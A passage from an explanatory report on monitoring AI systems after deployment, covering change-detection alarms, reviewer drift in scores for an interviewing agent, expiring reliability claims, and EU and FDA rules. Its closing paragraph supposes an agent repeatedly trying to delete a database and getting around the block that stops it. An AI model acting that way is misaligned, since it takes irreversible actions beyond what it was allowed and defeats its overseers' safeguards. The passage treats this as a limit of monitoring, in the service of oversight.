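Prinster and colleagues tested their method, WATCH, on three datasets by introducing harmful changes in the right answers. When both methods allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, WATCH detected the changes after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537 to 803. The gap was much smaller when both methods guaranteed only a long average time between false alarms. WATCH then needed 102 to 156 cases and the older method needed 111 to 193, and on one dataset the two were about equal.

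The models in these experiments were small neural networks for numerical data and simple images, so the results may not carry over to language models. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected their theory, an earlier version of which omitted the condition that new data may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. They report that their experiments meet this condition. An agent might not, because the order of its earlier actions can determine which inputs it receives next.

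### How many failures it takes to notice

If a system's failure rate rises from one in 100,000 uses to one in 10,000, a service with a million uses a day goes from about 10 failures a day to about 100. A service with a thousand uses a day goes from an average of one failure every hundred days to one every ten.

In the betting method, a gambler bets on the higher failure rate. The gambler's money grows tenfold after each failure and shrinks by about 0.009% after each success. At the old rate, the gambler would break even on average. If the alarm is set to go off when the money reaches 100 times the starting sum, and the change happens when monitoring begins, detection takes about 39,000 uses on average. The large service reaches that number in just under an hour, and the small one in about 39 days.

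Both services have about four failures before the alarm. The alarm comes much sooner at the large service, but no fewer people are harmed. If staff review only a random tenth of the uses and learn of no other failures, about 40 failures happen before the alarm, which takes more than a year at the small service.

### An interviewing agent and its reviewers

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper from October 2026, Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an agent that interviews job candidates by video for the recruitment company micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using a checklist that covered problems such as delays, interruptions and frozen video.

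The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over that period. But a second reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. By 10 August this reviewer was scoring 43% of the batch, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August. The first reviewer scored every batch, and that reviewer's scores alone also show a clear improvement.

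A company could make the same mistake when an AI model does the scoring, since a new version of the model may be stricter than the old one. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers, so the company can measure the difference between them.

The agent's performance also changed without a new release. The largest change, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last release. Someone may have changed a setting outside the recorded code, or the supplier may have updated the underlying model without changing its name. The mix of candidates may also have changed. Interviews for software jobs rose from 17% of the total in March to 27% in May, and the researchers could not tell which candidates appeared in the recordings.

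Zhang and Esposito used the changes between releases to estimate how long an evaluation stays informative. After about five weeks without new scores, the uncertainty about the agent's performance was as large as the biggest change they had seen around a release. The 95% interval is wide, from one to 21 weeks, because the estimate rests on 14 batches and depends heavily on the change in late May. The estimate is better evidence that a score can go out of date between releases than of how fast.

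### Claims that expire

A reliability claim can include an expiry date. In Zhao's customer-support example, the company accepts a version of the model for a stated period and sets a review date. Certain changes, such as changes to the model, its prompts, its users or the way reviewers score it, require a new assessment before then. Light monitoring can continue between full tests, so the company does not need an expensive test campaign for every small release. The five-week estimate for Zara suggests choosing the date by working out when the uncertainty will be as large as a change that would matter.

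An increase in estimated risk can also be a trigger. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* proposes that a carmaker collect driving data from its whole fleet, update the operational profile and recompute the risk of accidents. If the risk exceeded a fixed limit, the carmaker would run more tests in the classes that now need them.

The proposed update adds new observations to the old counts, which can delay the trigger. Suppose steep hills made up 1% of a million recorded situations, and the fleet enters a city where they make up 20%. After 50,000 situations there, steep hills make up only 1.9% of the combined total. The calculation would greatly understate the risk in the new city unless the carmaker kept a separate profile for it.

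### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act contains similar ideas for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs ("feedback loops"). A hospital alarm that retrains on records its own warnings have changed could create such a loop. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so it also covers a fixed model whose users change. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

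In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describing future modifications and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each one. Congress approved these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The plans cover changes that the manufacturer intends to make, so monitoring is still needed to detect unexpected changes in the patient population.

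### What monitoring misses or finds too late

An alarm can't sound until the information it depends on arrives. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow right answers to arrive late and in batches, but if a bank learns only after a year which borrowers have defaulted, its alarm will be at least a year late. In each batch of Zara's interviews, half the scores arrived about a week after the interview. Some answers never arrive, as when a doctor overlooks a growth and the patient moves away.

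User complaints are faster but incomplete, because many people who experience a failure do not report it. The number of complaints also depends on how many people use the system. Zara's interviews roughly doubled between May and September while interview-related complaints stayed about level, so complaints per interview fell by about 7% a month. The number of complaints alone would not have shown this improvement.

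Reviewers may also miss problems that their checklist does not cover. In a test version of Zara that never reached candidates, one reviewer's average overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10. The checklist scores barely changed, so a monitor that used only those scores would have raised no alarm.

The most serious limit of monitoring failures is that some failures must happen before it can detect a problem. In the betting example, the alarm came after about four, which may be acceptable for wrong refunds but not for deleted medical records. Stepwise extension doesn't remove this risk, since a fleet that doubles after a month without failures may still have a 2.6% chance of failure in the next month. When a single failure can't be undone, the case that most concerns Yudkowsky and Soares, the developer has to rely on restrictions that block the harmful action or on warning signs that come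 before it. One such sign is an agent's blocked attempts to delete a database. Counting them helps only if they come before a successful deletion, and an agent that finds a way around the block may succeed on its first try.
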